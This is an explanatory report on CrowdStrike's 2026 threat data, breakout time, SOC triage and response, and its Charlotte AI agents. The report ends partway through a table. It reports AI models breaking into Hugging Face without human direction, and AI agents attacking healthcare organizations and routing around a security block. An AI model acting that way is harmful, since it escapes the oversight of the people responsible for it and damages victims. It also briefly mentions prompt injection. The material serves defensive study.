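# CrowdStrike's case for AI-powered defense after its 2026 Global Threat Report

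## How intrusions unfold and how defenders respond

CrowdStrike is a cybersecurity company that sells software that watches computers for signs of attack, along with the services of analysts who monitor them for customers. It also publishes an annual survey of the attackers it tracks. In its *2026 Global Threat Report*, published on 24 February 2026, the company argues that AI has made attackers faster and more active, to the point where criminal intruders need 29 minutes on average to spread from the first machine they enter. It concludes that analysts struggle to keep up unaided, so organizations must add AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions with little or no human direction.

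The argument compares the steps an intruder takes with the steps a defender takes in response. Both sequences are older than the AI tools now in dispute.

### From a stolen password to ransomware

Many intrusions begin with an ordinary login. The DFIR Report's *Cat's Got Your Files* reconstructs one in which the intruder used a valid username and password to connect through Remote Desktop Protocol, the Windows feature for operating a computer remotely. The password had probably come from password-stealing malware, an earlier data breach, or a broker who sells access to other criminals.

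Within minutes the intruder used a second stolen account, belonging to a domain administrator, to move to a domain controller. This is the server that decides who may log in to what on a Windows network. Spreading from one compromised system or account to others in the same organization is called lateral movement, and here it gave the intruder control of the accounts on the whole network. The intruder created several accounts with names resembling real ones and put them in privileged groups. They then mapped the file shares and the servers that host virtual machines, created one more look-alike account, and paused.

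Later the intruder gathered sensitive files from several shares, compressed them and uploaded them to a temporary file-sharing site. According to Gurucul's *Cat’s got your files* (2025), a security vendor's summary of the same case, the intruder then deleted the backup jobs and ran Lynx ransomware on the backup and file servers, about 178 hours after the first login. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. A victim with sound backups can refuse to pay, so attackers go after the backups first. They can also threaten to publish the files they stole.

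Intruders can get into a company's network with a phone call instead of a stolen password. CrowdStrike describes a mid-2025 intrusion by a criminal group it calls SCATTERED SPIDER (its names show the type of group, for example SPIDER for criminal and PANDA for Chinese). The caller persuaded a help desk to agree to a password reset. Within fifteen minutes the group had logged in and was searching the company's documents for descriptions of its network. Within an hour it was on a virtual desktop, listing users and computers. By the ninety-minute mark it had used a second compromised account to find the password for the console that controls the company's virtual machines. By the third hour it had attached the domain controller's virtual disk to another virtual machine that had no security software, and copied the database that holds the domain's passwords in scrambled form.

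Neither story involves much malware before the final stage. CrowdStrike reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved none. The intruder logs in, searches for files and runs administrative tools, just as employees do. CrowdStrike's *What is Lateral Movement?* says that movement between machines can also pass for normal network traffic. Most of the defender's difficulty comes from telling the intruder's activity apart from legitimate work.

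### Breakout time

CrowdStrike (2026) defines breakout time as the period between an intruder's initial access and their lateral movement onto another system. That movement matters because the defender must then find an unknown number of compromised machines or accounts, rather than deal with just one.

The company introduced the measure in its 2018 report, when the average was 1 hour 58 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *How to Contain an Incident*. At the time, CrowdStrike also promoted a target based on the measure, the "1-10-60 rule", under which a good team detects an intrusion within one minute, understands it within ten and ejects the intruder within an hour. That left some slack when the average was nearly two hours, but with an average of 29 minutes, a team that takes the full hour meets the rule and is still about half an hour too late.

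One limit of average breakout time is that it depends on which intrusions are counted. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* explains that the averages covering 2018 counted intrusions in which the company had detected lateral movement and could attribute the attack to a known actor. An intruder caught on the first machine has no breakout time, so the average excludes that case. If defenders get better at catching slow intruders before they move, the average falls even if no intruder has become faster.

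Breakout time is also a poor measure of how soon damage occurs. In the Lynx case, the intruder broke out within minutes but took more than a week to deploy the ransomware, so a defender who missed the breakout still had days to prevent the worst of the damage. In contrast, data theft began within minutes at an American law firm in 2025. A caller from a group CrowdStrike names CHATTY SPIDER talked an employee into granting control of a workstation through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help tool. Less than three minutes later, the caller ran a file-transfer program. The firewall blocked it, and within ten seconds the caller had opened Google Drive instead. The upload was under way just after the four-minute mark, and CrowdStrike's threat hunters spotted the activity before the theft was complete. This group doesn't need to break out because it takes data only from the first machine and the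 network shares that machine can reach.

### The defender's chain

An organization's security operations center, or SOC, watches its systems for attacks and responds to them. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this work. It starts from the event, meaning anything observable that happens on a computing asset, such as a login attempt or a software update. Nearly all events are harmless. The SOC has to find the few that amount to an incident, stop the incident from spreading, and repair the damage.

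Devices, accounts and services produce a continuous stream of records, called telemetry, which two kinds of software turn into alerts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) runs on the computer itself, where it records activity, raises an alert when something looks wrong, and can cut the machine off from the network. A security information and event management (SIEM) system is a central log system. As the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains, it gathers scattered logs into one place and applies rules and filters to them. A SIEM can therefore connect records that are unremarkable alone. For example, a rule can raise an alert when an administrator's account logs in from a computer it has never used before and a new privileged account appears on the domain controller two minutes later.

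*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites practitioners' reports that SIEMs at some large companies take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day and run hundreds or thousands of detection rules over them. SOCs write those rules broadly to miss few attacks, which produces more alerts than their staff can examine. When Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked practitioners what triggers a response from their team, 86% named endpoint alerts and 78% automated SIEM alerts, but 77% also named reports from users and 63% named evidence found by their own threat hunters.

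The response first has to wait for a person at triage, which means deciding whether an alert is a real attack and how urgent it is. In a conventional SOC, this falls to "Tier 1" analysts, who are often junior. According to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), they review alerts one at a time, dismiss the false positives and pass the rest up. An unusual administrator login may be an attack or just an administrator on holiday, and sometimes the only way to find out is to call and ask. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by TandemTrace, calculates that a mid-sized organization with 4,500 alerts a day would need 750 hours of work daily to give each one ten minutes, or nearly 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts without a break. Filtering and grouping remove a good part of this load before an analyst sees it, so the figure isn't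 a staffing plan, but it does show why some alerts get only a glance and others get nothing. Crowley's respondents chose the lack of skilled staff more often than any other operational problem, although only 14% chose it.

An alert that isn't dismissed in triage goes to a "Tier 2" analyst, who works out what happened in what order, which machines and accounts the intruder touched, and how they got in. (The most experienced staff, "Tier 3", handle major incidents and hunt for intruders who haven't triggered an alert.) Nelson and colleagues say that estimating an incident's size is one of the hardest parts of the job, and they warn that a superficial search can leave the intruder at work elsewhere. In the Lynx case, an analyst who disabled the first stolen account and closed the ticket would have left the intruder with a domain administrator's password and a handful of look-alike accounts.

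Containment stops an intrusion from spreading, usually by isolating a machine or disabling an account. With EDR, responders can isolate a machine by issuing a command that blocks its network traffic. CrowdStrike's version still lets them connect to the machine and inspect it. Antivirus software already quarantines malicious files automatically, and Nelson and colleagues suggest that organizations consider automating further steps, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, provided that staff can also choose actions by hand.

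Larger steps need authorization because they can disrupt more of the organization. Taking a domain controller offline, for example, can stop a whole company from logging in, whereas isolating a laptop by mistake interrupts one employee's work for a morning. An organization's leaders may reserve the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service, and its incident policy should specify who may disconnect what. Teams occasionally delay containment on purpose to watch the intruder and gather evidence, a tactic that Nelson and colleagues call dangerous because the intruder may use the time to reach other systems.

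Staff then remove the intruder's tools and accounts, fix the weakness that let the intruder in, restore systems from clean backups and change passwords. Recovery often takes weeks or months, and a faster SOC helps staff here mainly by limiting the damage they have to repair.

Defenders have been automating parts of this chain for years. The standard tool is SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), which runs predefined "playbooks" that take specified actions, such as isolating the affected machine, when a specified event occurs. The Australian Signals Directorate presents SOAR as a complement to human responders and warns that it can significantly disrupt an organization's services if it acts against normal activity. The agency therefore advises making sure the SIEM's alerts are accurate before attaching automatic actions to them. A playbook runs the same steps each time it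 is triggered, whereas an AI agent chooses its next step based on what it has just found.

Most SOCs already use some form of AI, though often informally. In Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools and 36% had made them a defined part of how the SOC works.

Organizations that cannot staff all this around the clock can buy managed detection and response (MDR), in which an outside company's analysts watch and respond on the customer's behalf, sometimes only at night or only for the first look at each alert. A provider that sees a trick at one client can look for it at all the others, which no single customer could do. Nelson and colleagues caution that the contract has to specify whether the provider may act alone, for example by deactivating a service at once, since otherwise the response is delayed until someone at the customer is available. They also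 warn that attackers who compromise a provider with privileged access to many networks can use that access to enter them.

### What CrowdStrike can see and what it sells

CrowdStrike sells products or services for nearly every step in this process. Its Falcon platform includes an EDR sensor, a SIEM and a SOAR tool, and its MDR service, Falcon Complete, adds the company's own analysts. The sensors and connected systems send back trillions of events, by CrowdStrike's count, from endpoints, cloud systems, user accounts and networks. One team hunts for intruders in this telemetry, and another sorts the activity by attacker. By the end of 2025, the company was tracking 281 adversaries it had named.

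Few organizations hold data like this, and breakout time is hard to measure without it. A sensor that was running before the breach can show that the caller at the law firm opened Google Drive ten seconds after the firewall blocked the first attempt. Investigators who arrive afterward have to reconstruct the timing from whatever logs survive.

CrowdStrike's data is still partial. Its customers chose to buy its products, so they are an unrepresentative sample of victims, and its sensors cover only the machines they are installed on. The company reports that ransomware groups now try to avoid those machines. In its three-hour SCATTERED SPIDER case, the intruders touched only one of them. When intruders first get in through an unmonitored device, the recorded start of the intrusion may be later than the real one, which would make the measured breakout time too short.

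CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the speeds it reports, because it sells automated defense and the case for buying it grows stronger the faster intruders move. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) quoted Adam Meyers, its head of counter adversary operations, as saying, "Security teams must operate faster than the adversary to win." Eight pages listing the company's products and services directly follow the report's recommendations. This does not make the figures wrong, but outsiders cannot recompute the averages because the customer telemetry behind them is private. The best available check is to compare them with what other investigators have measured in their own cases.

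## What CrowdStrike recommends and why

CrowdStrike ends its February report with seven recommendations and calls for AI agents in one sentence of one of them. Most of the other advice is conventional security practice. The company bases its case for AI on an argument about speed, which it makes mainly in the foreword and introduction.

### The seven recommendations

Much of the advice aims to keep intruders out or limit how far they get. CrowdStrike tells organizations to "treat identity and SaaS as primary attack surfaces". SaaS, or software as a service, means applications such as email and file storage that a company rents and uses over the internet. An attack surface is everything an intruder could try to enter through. In practice, this means requiring a second proof of identity that a fake login page cannot capture, such as a hardware key, giving each account, including those used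 by programs, only the access it needs, and watching for odd behavior in SaaS applications. In the Lynx case, the first stolen password would probably have been useless on its own if the remote login had also required a hardware key.

CrowdStrike recommends fast patching for edge devices, such as firewalls and the VPN gateways staff use to connect from home, which sit at the boundary between a company's network and the internet. These devices often lack EDR, and by the company's count 40% of the vulnerabilities that China-linked groups exploited in 2025 were in internet-facing devices. CrowdStrike also recommends logging on firewalls, VPNs and virtualization platforms, and dividing the network into segments so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others. The SCATTERED SPIDER intruders accessed the password database through the console for virtual machines, and CrowdStrike says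 a SIEM that collects that console's logs can detect this technique.

Attackers also get in through software suppliers. In November 2025, they compromised 690 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code that programmers build into their own products, and used them to spread a self-copying program that steals credentials. CrowdStrike advises organizations to assess their suppliers' security, check the outside code they depend on, scan their code repositories, and enforce code signing, which lets a computer detect forged updates.

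CrowdStrike says employees should practice with the tricks attackers use, including phone calls. Security teams should talk through simulated incidents and run exercises in which one group attacks and another defends. Strong procedures for verifying identity, the measure most relevant to the SCATTERED SPIDER phone call, oddly appear under the heading about securing AI.

CrowdStrike's advice on securing AI mostly concerns the AI that an organization already uses for ordinary business. It wants companies to monitor which AI tools employees use and to classify data so that sensitive material doesn't leak into them. Companies that build their own AI systems should protect them from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads. Securing AI is the newest item on the list, though the access controls, vendor assessments and configuration checks it involves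 are old methods applied to new software.

CrowdStrike also asks organizations to "eliminate cross-domain blind spots". A domain is a part of an organization's technology, such as its laptops, cloud servers or user accounts. Separate teams often triage the alerts from each domain, so nobody sees that a strange login and a strange download belong to the same intrusion. The remedy is to collect and connect the telemetry in one place. This advice is sound, and it also favors CrowdStrike, whose chief executive, Kurtz, writes in the foreword that stopping breaches now takes "a single platform".

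CrowdStrike recommends defensive AI as part of its advice on threat hunting. It first advises organizations to learn which groups are likely to target them and how those groups work, then to search for traces of them before any alert goes off. To keep up with attackers who use AI, organizations "must augment analysts with specialized AI agents" for intelligence work, hunting, triage and response. The word "must" is strong, but CrowdStrike also uses it in its advice on login security. "Augment" could mean anything from using an agent that only summarizes alerts for an analyst to using one that disables accounts without an analyst's approval.

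### The argument from speed

The reasoning behind that sentence runs roughly as follows:

1. Criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread from the first machine, and the fastest took 27 seconds.
2. In 82% of detections there is no malware, so blocking malicious files does not settle the matter. Somebody or something has to judge whether the activity is legitimate.
3. People working alone cannot make that judgment quickly enough.
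4. Defenders therefore have to respond at "machine speed", with AI agents doing part of the work.

Average breakout time fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 in 2025, which CrowdStrike correctly describes as a 65% increase in speed. The same drop left defenders with about 40% less time, which is the more useful figure for a SOC.

CrowdStrike gives less evidence for its claim about people. It writes in the introduction that "human-only analysis struggles to keep pace," but gives no figure. Human-only analysis is also a weak baseline, because hardly any SOC works that way. EDR and SIEM software already does most of the detecting, and Crowley found that most SOCs already use some AI. The realistic comparison is between analysts with today's automation and analysts who also have agents to investigate for them.

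CrowdStrike's earlier article, *AI vs. AI*, makes the argument more carefully. The company says that human judgment alone cannot match the scale or speed of an attacker using AI, but that automation alone grasps nuance and intent less well than human experts do, so the two should make up for each other's weaknesses. To show what defenders face, CrowdStrike's engineers built an AI-driven system that could run a multi-stage attack within minutes. In the demonstration, it mapped a machine, collected cloud credentials, looked for ways to gain further privileges and prepared stolen files for removal. The engineers had switched off the preventive features of CrowdStrike's own software so that the attack could run to the end. The demonstration therefore shows how an AI-assisted attack might proceed when nothing blocks it, but not how often ordinary protections would have stopped it at the start.

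Responding at machine speed doesn't require AI agents. A SOAR playbook already does it, but it can't determine whether an unusual login by an administrator is an attack. If most intrusions involved a known malicious file, playbooks would be enough however fast the intruders moved. The case for AI agents therefore depends more on the 82% of detections that were malware-free than on the 29-minute average breakout time.

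### What the timing condition demands

The argument implies a condition that a defender has to meet to stop an intruder on the first machine:

**detection + triage + investigation + containment < breakout time**

Detection time here runs from the intruder's first access to the first alert. Each later term includes any time the case waits for someone to start work on it.

People can contain an intrusion within the 29-minute average, though it is demanding. A team that detects the intrusion in one minute and spends ten on triage and investigation has 18 left for containment, and an isolation command takes very little of that. The main problem is waiting. If the alert sits in a queue for 20 minutes before the team opens it, 31 minutes pass before anyone can act. Handing the case from a junior analyst to a senior one adds more time, as does telephoning the administrator whose account looks suspicious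 or finding a manager who may authorize a shutdown. AI agents can remove some of these delays because they don't leave alerts in a queue overnight. More staff, fewer false alerts, or standing permission for the night shift to isolate a laptop can also remove some of them.

A SOC that responds within the average breakout time can still be too late for most intruders. Suppose four intruders break out after 5, 10, 15 and 86 minutes. The average is 29 minutes, but a team that always needs 25 minutes stops only the slowest. Real breakout times are probably skewed in the same way, since none can be below zero and a few are very long. If so, more than half of intrusions are faster than the average, and a SOC that plans for 29 minutes will respond too late to most of them.

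In the fastest case, a 27-second breakout, an analyst could barely read the alert, so the whole response has to be automatic and someone must have approved it in advance. An AI agent may also be too slow. If it spent two minutes gathering and weighing records, it would finish a minute and a half after the breakout. Software that blocks the suspicious action as it happens could still work, as could a network in which the stolen account cannot reach a second machine.

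Segmentation and restricted privileges lengthen the breakout time, the other side of the inequality, because the intruder has to find another way through. Combined telemetry shortens detection and investigation, and rehearsals shorten the time people spend deciding. A hardware key that makes a stolen password useless keeps the intruder out in the first place. CrowdStrike's conventional recommendations therefore serve the same purpose as its AI agents, and the argument doesn't show that agents are the best or cheapest way to meet the condition.

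The inequality doesn't cover thieves who, like the caller at the law firm, don't need a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, describes a criminal group, SNARKY SPIDER, that tricks employees by phone into giving up their accounts and then takes data from the company's rented applications. In one case the group went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes. Defenders have to stop an attack like that before the data is taken, so a team that allows itself ten minutes to understand an alert would be too late.

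### Whether defense is keeping up

On 5 March 2026, the trade publication IT Brew published *The AI attack surface is increasing, but so is scalable AI-powered defense*, an article about the February report. IT Brew asked CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers whether AI-based defenses are keeping up. He answered that businesses defending themselves with AI have started to scale up "for the first time, really ever".

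Meyers explained this with what he called the defender's dilemma: the defender has to be right every time, while the attacker needs to get lucky only once. He said AI tools let a defender work much more quickly, which makes it possible to "invert" the dilemma. He didn't say how, but he may have meant that an intruder who is already inside also has to get every step right. Searching for files, trying a password and connecting to a server each risk an alert, and the defender needs to catch only one. Speed would matter because the defender has to react before the intruder finishes.

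Meyers also warned that companies racing to release AI products often neglect basics such as logs and audit trails. Without those, a security team can't tell who has been using a model or for what. He called AI a "double-edged sword" because businesses that adopt it are "opening up their attack surface".

The article gives little evidence for the defense half of its headline. For attackers, it cites CrowdStrike's figure of an 89% rise in attacks by groups that use AI. For defenders, it has Meyers's statement and a sentence saying that large providers such as Microsoft use AI to detect malware, prevent fraud and summarize incidents. It gives no figures for response times, intrusions stopped, or how many defenders have scaled their use of AI. The recommendations that IT Brew quotes all come from the passage on securing AI, so readers would not learn from them that CrowdStrike wants AI agents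 in the SOC.

IT Brew had earlier reached a gloomier verdict on equally thin evidence. Higgins wrote in *AI arms race continues, with attackers and defenders vying for position* that attackers were having more success so far. He attributed this to the rules that defenders have to follow and attackers don't. Cristian Rodriguez, a field technology chief at CrowdStrike, gave him the example of change management, the approvals and scheduled windows that a company requires before anyone alters its systems. Intruders ignore these requirements and will work on holidays. Faster analysis cannot remove the delay in Rodriguez's example, because an agent that reaches the right verdict in a minute still has to wait if company policy requires a person to approve its actions.

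### If there is no window left

Six months after the report, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, discarded breakout time, the measure on which the argument rests. *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) quotes his keynote at the company's Las Vegas conference on 1 September, where he said that "breakout time is over" and that attacks now happen at "inference speed". Inference is the computation that produces an AI model's output, so on this account an attack advances as fast as a model can generate its next command. CrowdStrike used to call its fastest recorded breakout machine speed, but Kurtz reclassified it as "human speed with better tools" and concluded that defenders have "no time at all".

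He was responding to an incident that summer in which OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face without a human directing them. He argued that skilled attacks used to be scarce because they took a nation's money and patience, and that once anyone can carry them out by prompting a model, every attacker has the abilities of a state. CrowdStrike had been more restrained in February, when it wrote that some attackers had used AI agents with minimal oversight, but evidently not at scale.

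Taken literally, Kurtz's claim would defeat the February argument. If breakout time is zero, even AI agents can't contain an intrusion before breakout, because detection and containment always take some time. Buying faster agents would then be pointless.

CrowdStrike's own cases show that defenders have less time to respond than before, but still have some. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a case from an October CrowdStrike report in which an attacker used AI agents against at least 15 healthcare organizations in Argentina. At one of them, a security control blocked the agent's first attempt. The agent changed tactics 29 seconds later and went for the domain controller by another route. Seventeen minutes after that, it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the controller. No human team could have kept up with each move, but the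 block was a warning, and a team that acted on it within 15 minutes could have cut the agent off before it had the passwords.

Other speakers at the conference gave figures that fit this milder reading. Meyers still cited the 29-minute average and the 27-second record, and described an attack in which a language model drove more than 1,100 commands within minutes (Underhill, 2026, *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026*). He also said that such attackers complete whole intrusions in minutes and that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 of them in 30 days (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). The analyst Krista Case called Kurtz's speech a wake-up call but noted that attacks of this kind were not yet happening at scale (Villamil, 2026, *Autonomous red teaming debuts at CrowdStrike Fal.Con*).

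Even so, when defenders have only a few minutes to respond after a break-in, it becomes more important to close weaknesses beforehand. CrowdStrike's advice had been moving that way since the spring. In April it published *Frontier AI Is Collapsing the Exploit Window. Here’s How Defenders Must Respond* (2026), which covers an earlier period, between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its use in an attack. Three of the article's five requirements concern preparation: ranking vulnerabilities by whether an attacker could really use them, continuously checking which systems are reachable, and granting powerful access only for as long as a task needs it. CrowdStrike still called for moving from detection to containment "in minutes", so the April advice added to its February position rather than replacing it.

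The Threat Hunting Report, released in August, again has seven recommendations, and they show the same shift from February's list. The advice on patching edge devices has grown into "proactively reduce the attack surface across the enterprise", which covers excessive privileges, risky cloud settings and forgotten machines. CrowdStrike wrote in February that organizations "must" have AI agents, but now writes that agents "can further accelerate" the work. The softer wording doesn't mean much, because CrowdStrike also changed "must" to "should" in the advice on login security, and the introduction still describes AI-powered technologies as "required".

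August's figures give this earlier race a clock of its own. Of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026 where working attack code was public, 88% came within 48 hours of the code's release. This doesn't mean that attackers use 88% of vulnerabilities, since the figure leaves out every flaw that nobody exploited. In its summary of the findings, CrowdStrike (2026) says that the pattern predates the newest AI models, which it expects to shorten the time further. For the flaws that attackers do pick, the defender's condition becomes:

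**finding + prioritizing + fixing < time until exploitation**

A company that patches every 30 days can miss the two-day window after a disclosure by weeks, and Meyers told the September conference that the monthly cycle is becoming obsolete. He also said that the industry had identified roughly 7,400 vulnerabilities in June 2026. Nobody can fix that many that quickly, so most of the gain has to come from choosing the right ones to fix.

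AI also has a part in this version of the case, but a different one. On the day of Kurtz's speech, CrowdStrike (2026) launched two models, one that looks for ways to attack a customer's systems and one that closes them. But the weaknesses are familiar. In *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*, Alspach (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's product chief, AJ Shipley, as saying in November, "These are all preventable gaps. They're just going unprevented." Shipley said that only the speed and scale were new, not the techniques. Rodriguez compared companies with good control of accounts and vulnerabilities to clean rooms, and the rest to messy ones, where AI could quickly magnify the mess. On this view, the ordinary items on the February list matter more as attacks get faster.

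CrowdStrike's own data show that prevention has limits. Most detections involve no malware, and a patch does nothing against an intruder who logs in with a real password. Some help desk will always approve a reset it shouldn't. The day after Kurtz declared that there was no time left, CrowdStrike (2026) announced AI agents that investigate several systems at once and cut the work from hours to minutes. The company evidently agrees that response still matters, because faster investigation helps only if intruders still need time.

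Columbus reports that by November CrowdStrike was moving away from breakout time and had six candidates to replace it, including the time a defender needs to revoke an AI agent's access, but no agreement on which to use. A new measure may well suit these attacks better. But if CrowdStrike stops publishing average breakout time, outsiders will lose the yearly figures that could have shown whether it kept falling after Kurtz declared the metric dead.

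## How CrowdStrike's automated detection and response works

CrowdStrike's system has to get from a raw event to a response within minutes, whichever measure replaces breakout time. It collects events, links them, raises detections, triages each one, investigates the serious ones, and responds. Each step after the first works only with what the previous one passes on, so an early mistake can make the later steps fail.

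In an invented example, Maria works in a company's finance department, and malware on her home computer has copied her session token. A website gives the browser this piece of data after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again at every click. Anyone with the token counts as logged in, without her password or hardware key. At 10:00 on Monday, a thief uses the token from a rented server to open the company's online file storage, and at 10:02 starts downloading 4,000 files.

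### From raw events to a detection

Falcon receives events from its sensors, SaaS applications and other vendors' products, such as firewalls. CrowdStrike connects to the SaaS applications through OAuth, a standard way for one online service to give another limited access, and reads their settings, accounts and activity. Pipelines clean, enrich and route the data from other vendors' products.

Maria's home computer has no sensor, so the theft of the token leaves no record. Her office laptop has one, but the thief never accesses it. The only direct evidence is in the file storage service's logs, which record her account being used from an unfamiliar address. If those logs arrive ten minutes late, or the company never connected the service, the later steps lack the data they need.

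The pipelines also filter out events to reduce noise and storage costs. CrowdStrike promises that its certified pipelines drop nothing relevant to security, but relevance is hard to judge in advance, since a single file download can seem irrelevant until someone learns that the session was stolen. In its announcement of the pipelines, CrowdStrike (2026) also warns that one missing field or a changed data format can disable a detection without anyone noticing. To prevent this, it tests and maintains the certified pipelines itself, starting with data from the security vendors Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks.

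The second step links the records. CrowdStrike's *The Architecture of Agentic Defense* (2026) describes Enterprise Graph, a layer over several databases that hold program activity, devices and accounts, risks, intelligence on attackers, and logs. A common data model converts each vendor's terms into shared ones, and a query engine routes each query to the database that holds the relevant data. The graph links Maria to both her storage account and her laptop. The download now looks suspicious, because she is working in the office while her account fetches files from a server abroad. If the storage service lists her under a former surname and nobody has matched the two names, the graph records her as two people and doesn't show the contradiction.

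In the third step, rules and models compare the linked activity with suspicious patterns and raise a detection when it matches. Maria's activity raises two detections, one because her session is active in two places and the other because she has downloaded far more than usual. Detection normally starts only after the system has stored the data and converted it to a common format, but CrowdStrike has begun running some detection logic inside the pipelines to save time. This should work better for a simple count of downloads than for a comparison between two locations, which needs records from more than one source.

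The AI agents described below start with a detection. A thief who rented a server in Maria's own city and took forty files an hour might not trigger one, and then even an excellent triage agent would have nothing to assess.

### Triage by Charlotte AI

Charlotte AI is CrowdStrike's name for the AI agents and assistants built into Falcon. CrowdStrike (2025) released its triage agent for endpoint detections in February 2025. The company trained it on millions of past decisions by the analysts of Falcon Complete, its MDR service. According to *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, the agent takes a detection from one of CrowdStrike's own products and returns a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation. CrowdStrike advertises an accuracy of over 98%, which measures the agent's agreement with those same analysts.

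*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version built by the company's researchers. The model reads a record of the program that set off the alert and the two programs before it in the chain that launched it. The record also includes how common the activity is, the suspected attack technique, and what analysts wrote about related alerts. In one example, the sensor had flagged PowerPoint for process injection, a way of hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program. The model dismissed the alert on the grounds that an ordinary Windows service had launched PowerPoint in the usual way, and that this was common both in the organization and elsewhere.

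The researchers started with an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA and about 388,000 detections that analysts had labeled. They first ran an automated search for the best instructions to give the model. When the search rewarded accuracy alone, it produced rigid rules, such as dismissing anything more common than a fixed threshold, so they also had another model score the quality of the reasoning. This lowered accuracy somewhat at that stage. Next, they had the model write out its reasoning on many detections and trained it on the examples where it reached the analyst's verdict. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict in the right format and 0 for anything else.

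The analysts' labels count as the truth throughout, so the model can also learn mistakes that analysts make regularly. For detections that the model got wrong, the researchers gave it the right answer and had it write a justification. They kept only justifications that read like independent analysis, because in early attempts the model simply remarked that it had been given the answer. Such an explanation gives an analyst something to check, but it doesn't prove how the model reached its verdict.

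The confidence score needed a separate solution. A model that has just written "this detection is malicious" is almost certain to give "malicious" as its verdict, whether or not it is right, so the probability of that word says little. Khanna and colleagues trained a second model, the calibrator, to read the detection, the reasoning and the verdict and judge whether the verdict is correct. If it gives the answer "correct" a raw score of *a* and "incorrect" a raw score of *b*, then:

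**confidence = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)**

Without this training, the calibrator's scores clustered around 0.73, which left no useful threshold for separating good verdicts from bad ones.

Analysts told the researchers they would be comfortable closing alerts automatically at 98% precision, meaning that 98 of every 100 closed alerts are harmless and the other two are real threats that nobody looks at. A threshold's precision can also fall over time. The one that achieved 98% on the validation data achieved about 91% on the following week's detections. Customers who automate closures therefore have to keep checking a sample of them.

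CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* presents this step-by-step reasoning as the direction for its triage product. The product's existing models already return verdicts with calibrated confidence. The research version covers only alerts from Windows computers, so it couldn't assess Maria's. The product covers more, but CrowdStrike's 2025 data sheet, *Charlotte AI*, lists endpoint, identity and cloud detections, not SaaS. So the triage agent might handle the identity alert about her session but not the SaaS alert about her downloads. Suppose it returns "true positive" with a confidence of 91, recommends ending the session, and explains that the session is active in two places.

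### Several agents on one case

A serious detection then goes to an orchestrator, an agent that starts specialist agents and combines their findings. The specialists work in parallel, each on one part of the organization's technology, and share findings through a common memory. They reach a single verdict, then either clear the alert or pass it to an analyst with the evidence attached. According to Channel Insider's *CrowdStrike Agentic SOC Adds Coordinated Multi-Agent AI*, analysts benefit because they can evaluate one verdict instead of reconciling a set of findings by hand.

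In Maria's case, the endpoint agent finds that her laptop isn't downloading anything. The identity agent finds no new login behind the foreign session, which suggests a copied token. The SaaS agent lists the files taken and checks whether the thief has connected an outside application that would keep its access after the session ends. The cloud agent finds nothing unusual. The network agent doesn't either, because the thief's traffic runs directly between the rented server and the storage service. Together, the foreign session and the lack of downloads on the laptop are evidence that someone else is using Maria's account.

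That is a good argument for investigating across domains if the agents cover the ones that matter. CrowdStrike's September press release names endpoint, identity, SaaS, cloud and network. *Unleash mission-ready agents*, CrowdStrike's list of ready-made agents, instead says the investigation agents work across endpoint, identity, cloud, AI and data security detections. A buyer worried mainly about theft from SaaS applications should ask which list applies.

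The shared memory also stores decisions and corrections, which can help a great deal with later cases. In *Initial Experiences with CrowdStrike Agents in AgentWorks*, Yovanovich describes testing a custom triage agent in the summer of 2026. The agent found a colleague's note on an earlier alert for the same file and machine, and gave that decision due weight. But if an analyst closed an alert about mass downloads in Maria's department last quarter as normal accounting work, agents that rely on that note could dismiss the theft. Several agents could make the same mistake because they share a memory, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent investigators.

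How far the memory extends isn't entirely clear. The CrowdStrike press release describes it as spanning "every agent, investigation, and tenant" (a tenant is a separate customer environment), but the product announcement describes what agents learn in a customer's environment as unique to that organization. Both descriptions could be true if the memory spans only the tenants that one organization runs. Yovanovich's agent served many tenants from one parent account and kept their data separate whenever Yovanovich checked. But the platform didn't enforce this separation, which depended on the model following its instructions on every lookup, so a service provider with hundreds of clients would want a stronger safeguard.

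### Bounded autonomy

The last step is the response, which CrowdStrike runs through Charlotte Agentic SOAR. CrowdStrike says it combines its older workflow builder, Falcon Fusion SOAR, with AI agents, including ones that customers build in a tool called AgentWorks.

By default, Charlotte AI takes no response action, and its ready-made agents only produce information and recommendations. Customers can automate more under what CrowdStrike calls bounded autonomy, which its 2025 data sheet defines as letting users decide "what gets automated, when, and under what conditions". In Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency*, CrowdStrike technology chief Cristian Rodriguez said that teams can set confidence thresholds and adjust the AI's role to their tolerance for risk. Approval can also depend on how critical a machine is.

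An invented set of rules for Maria's employer might look like this:

| Verdict and confidence | Machine or account | Action | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
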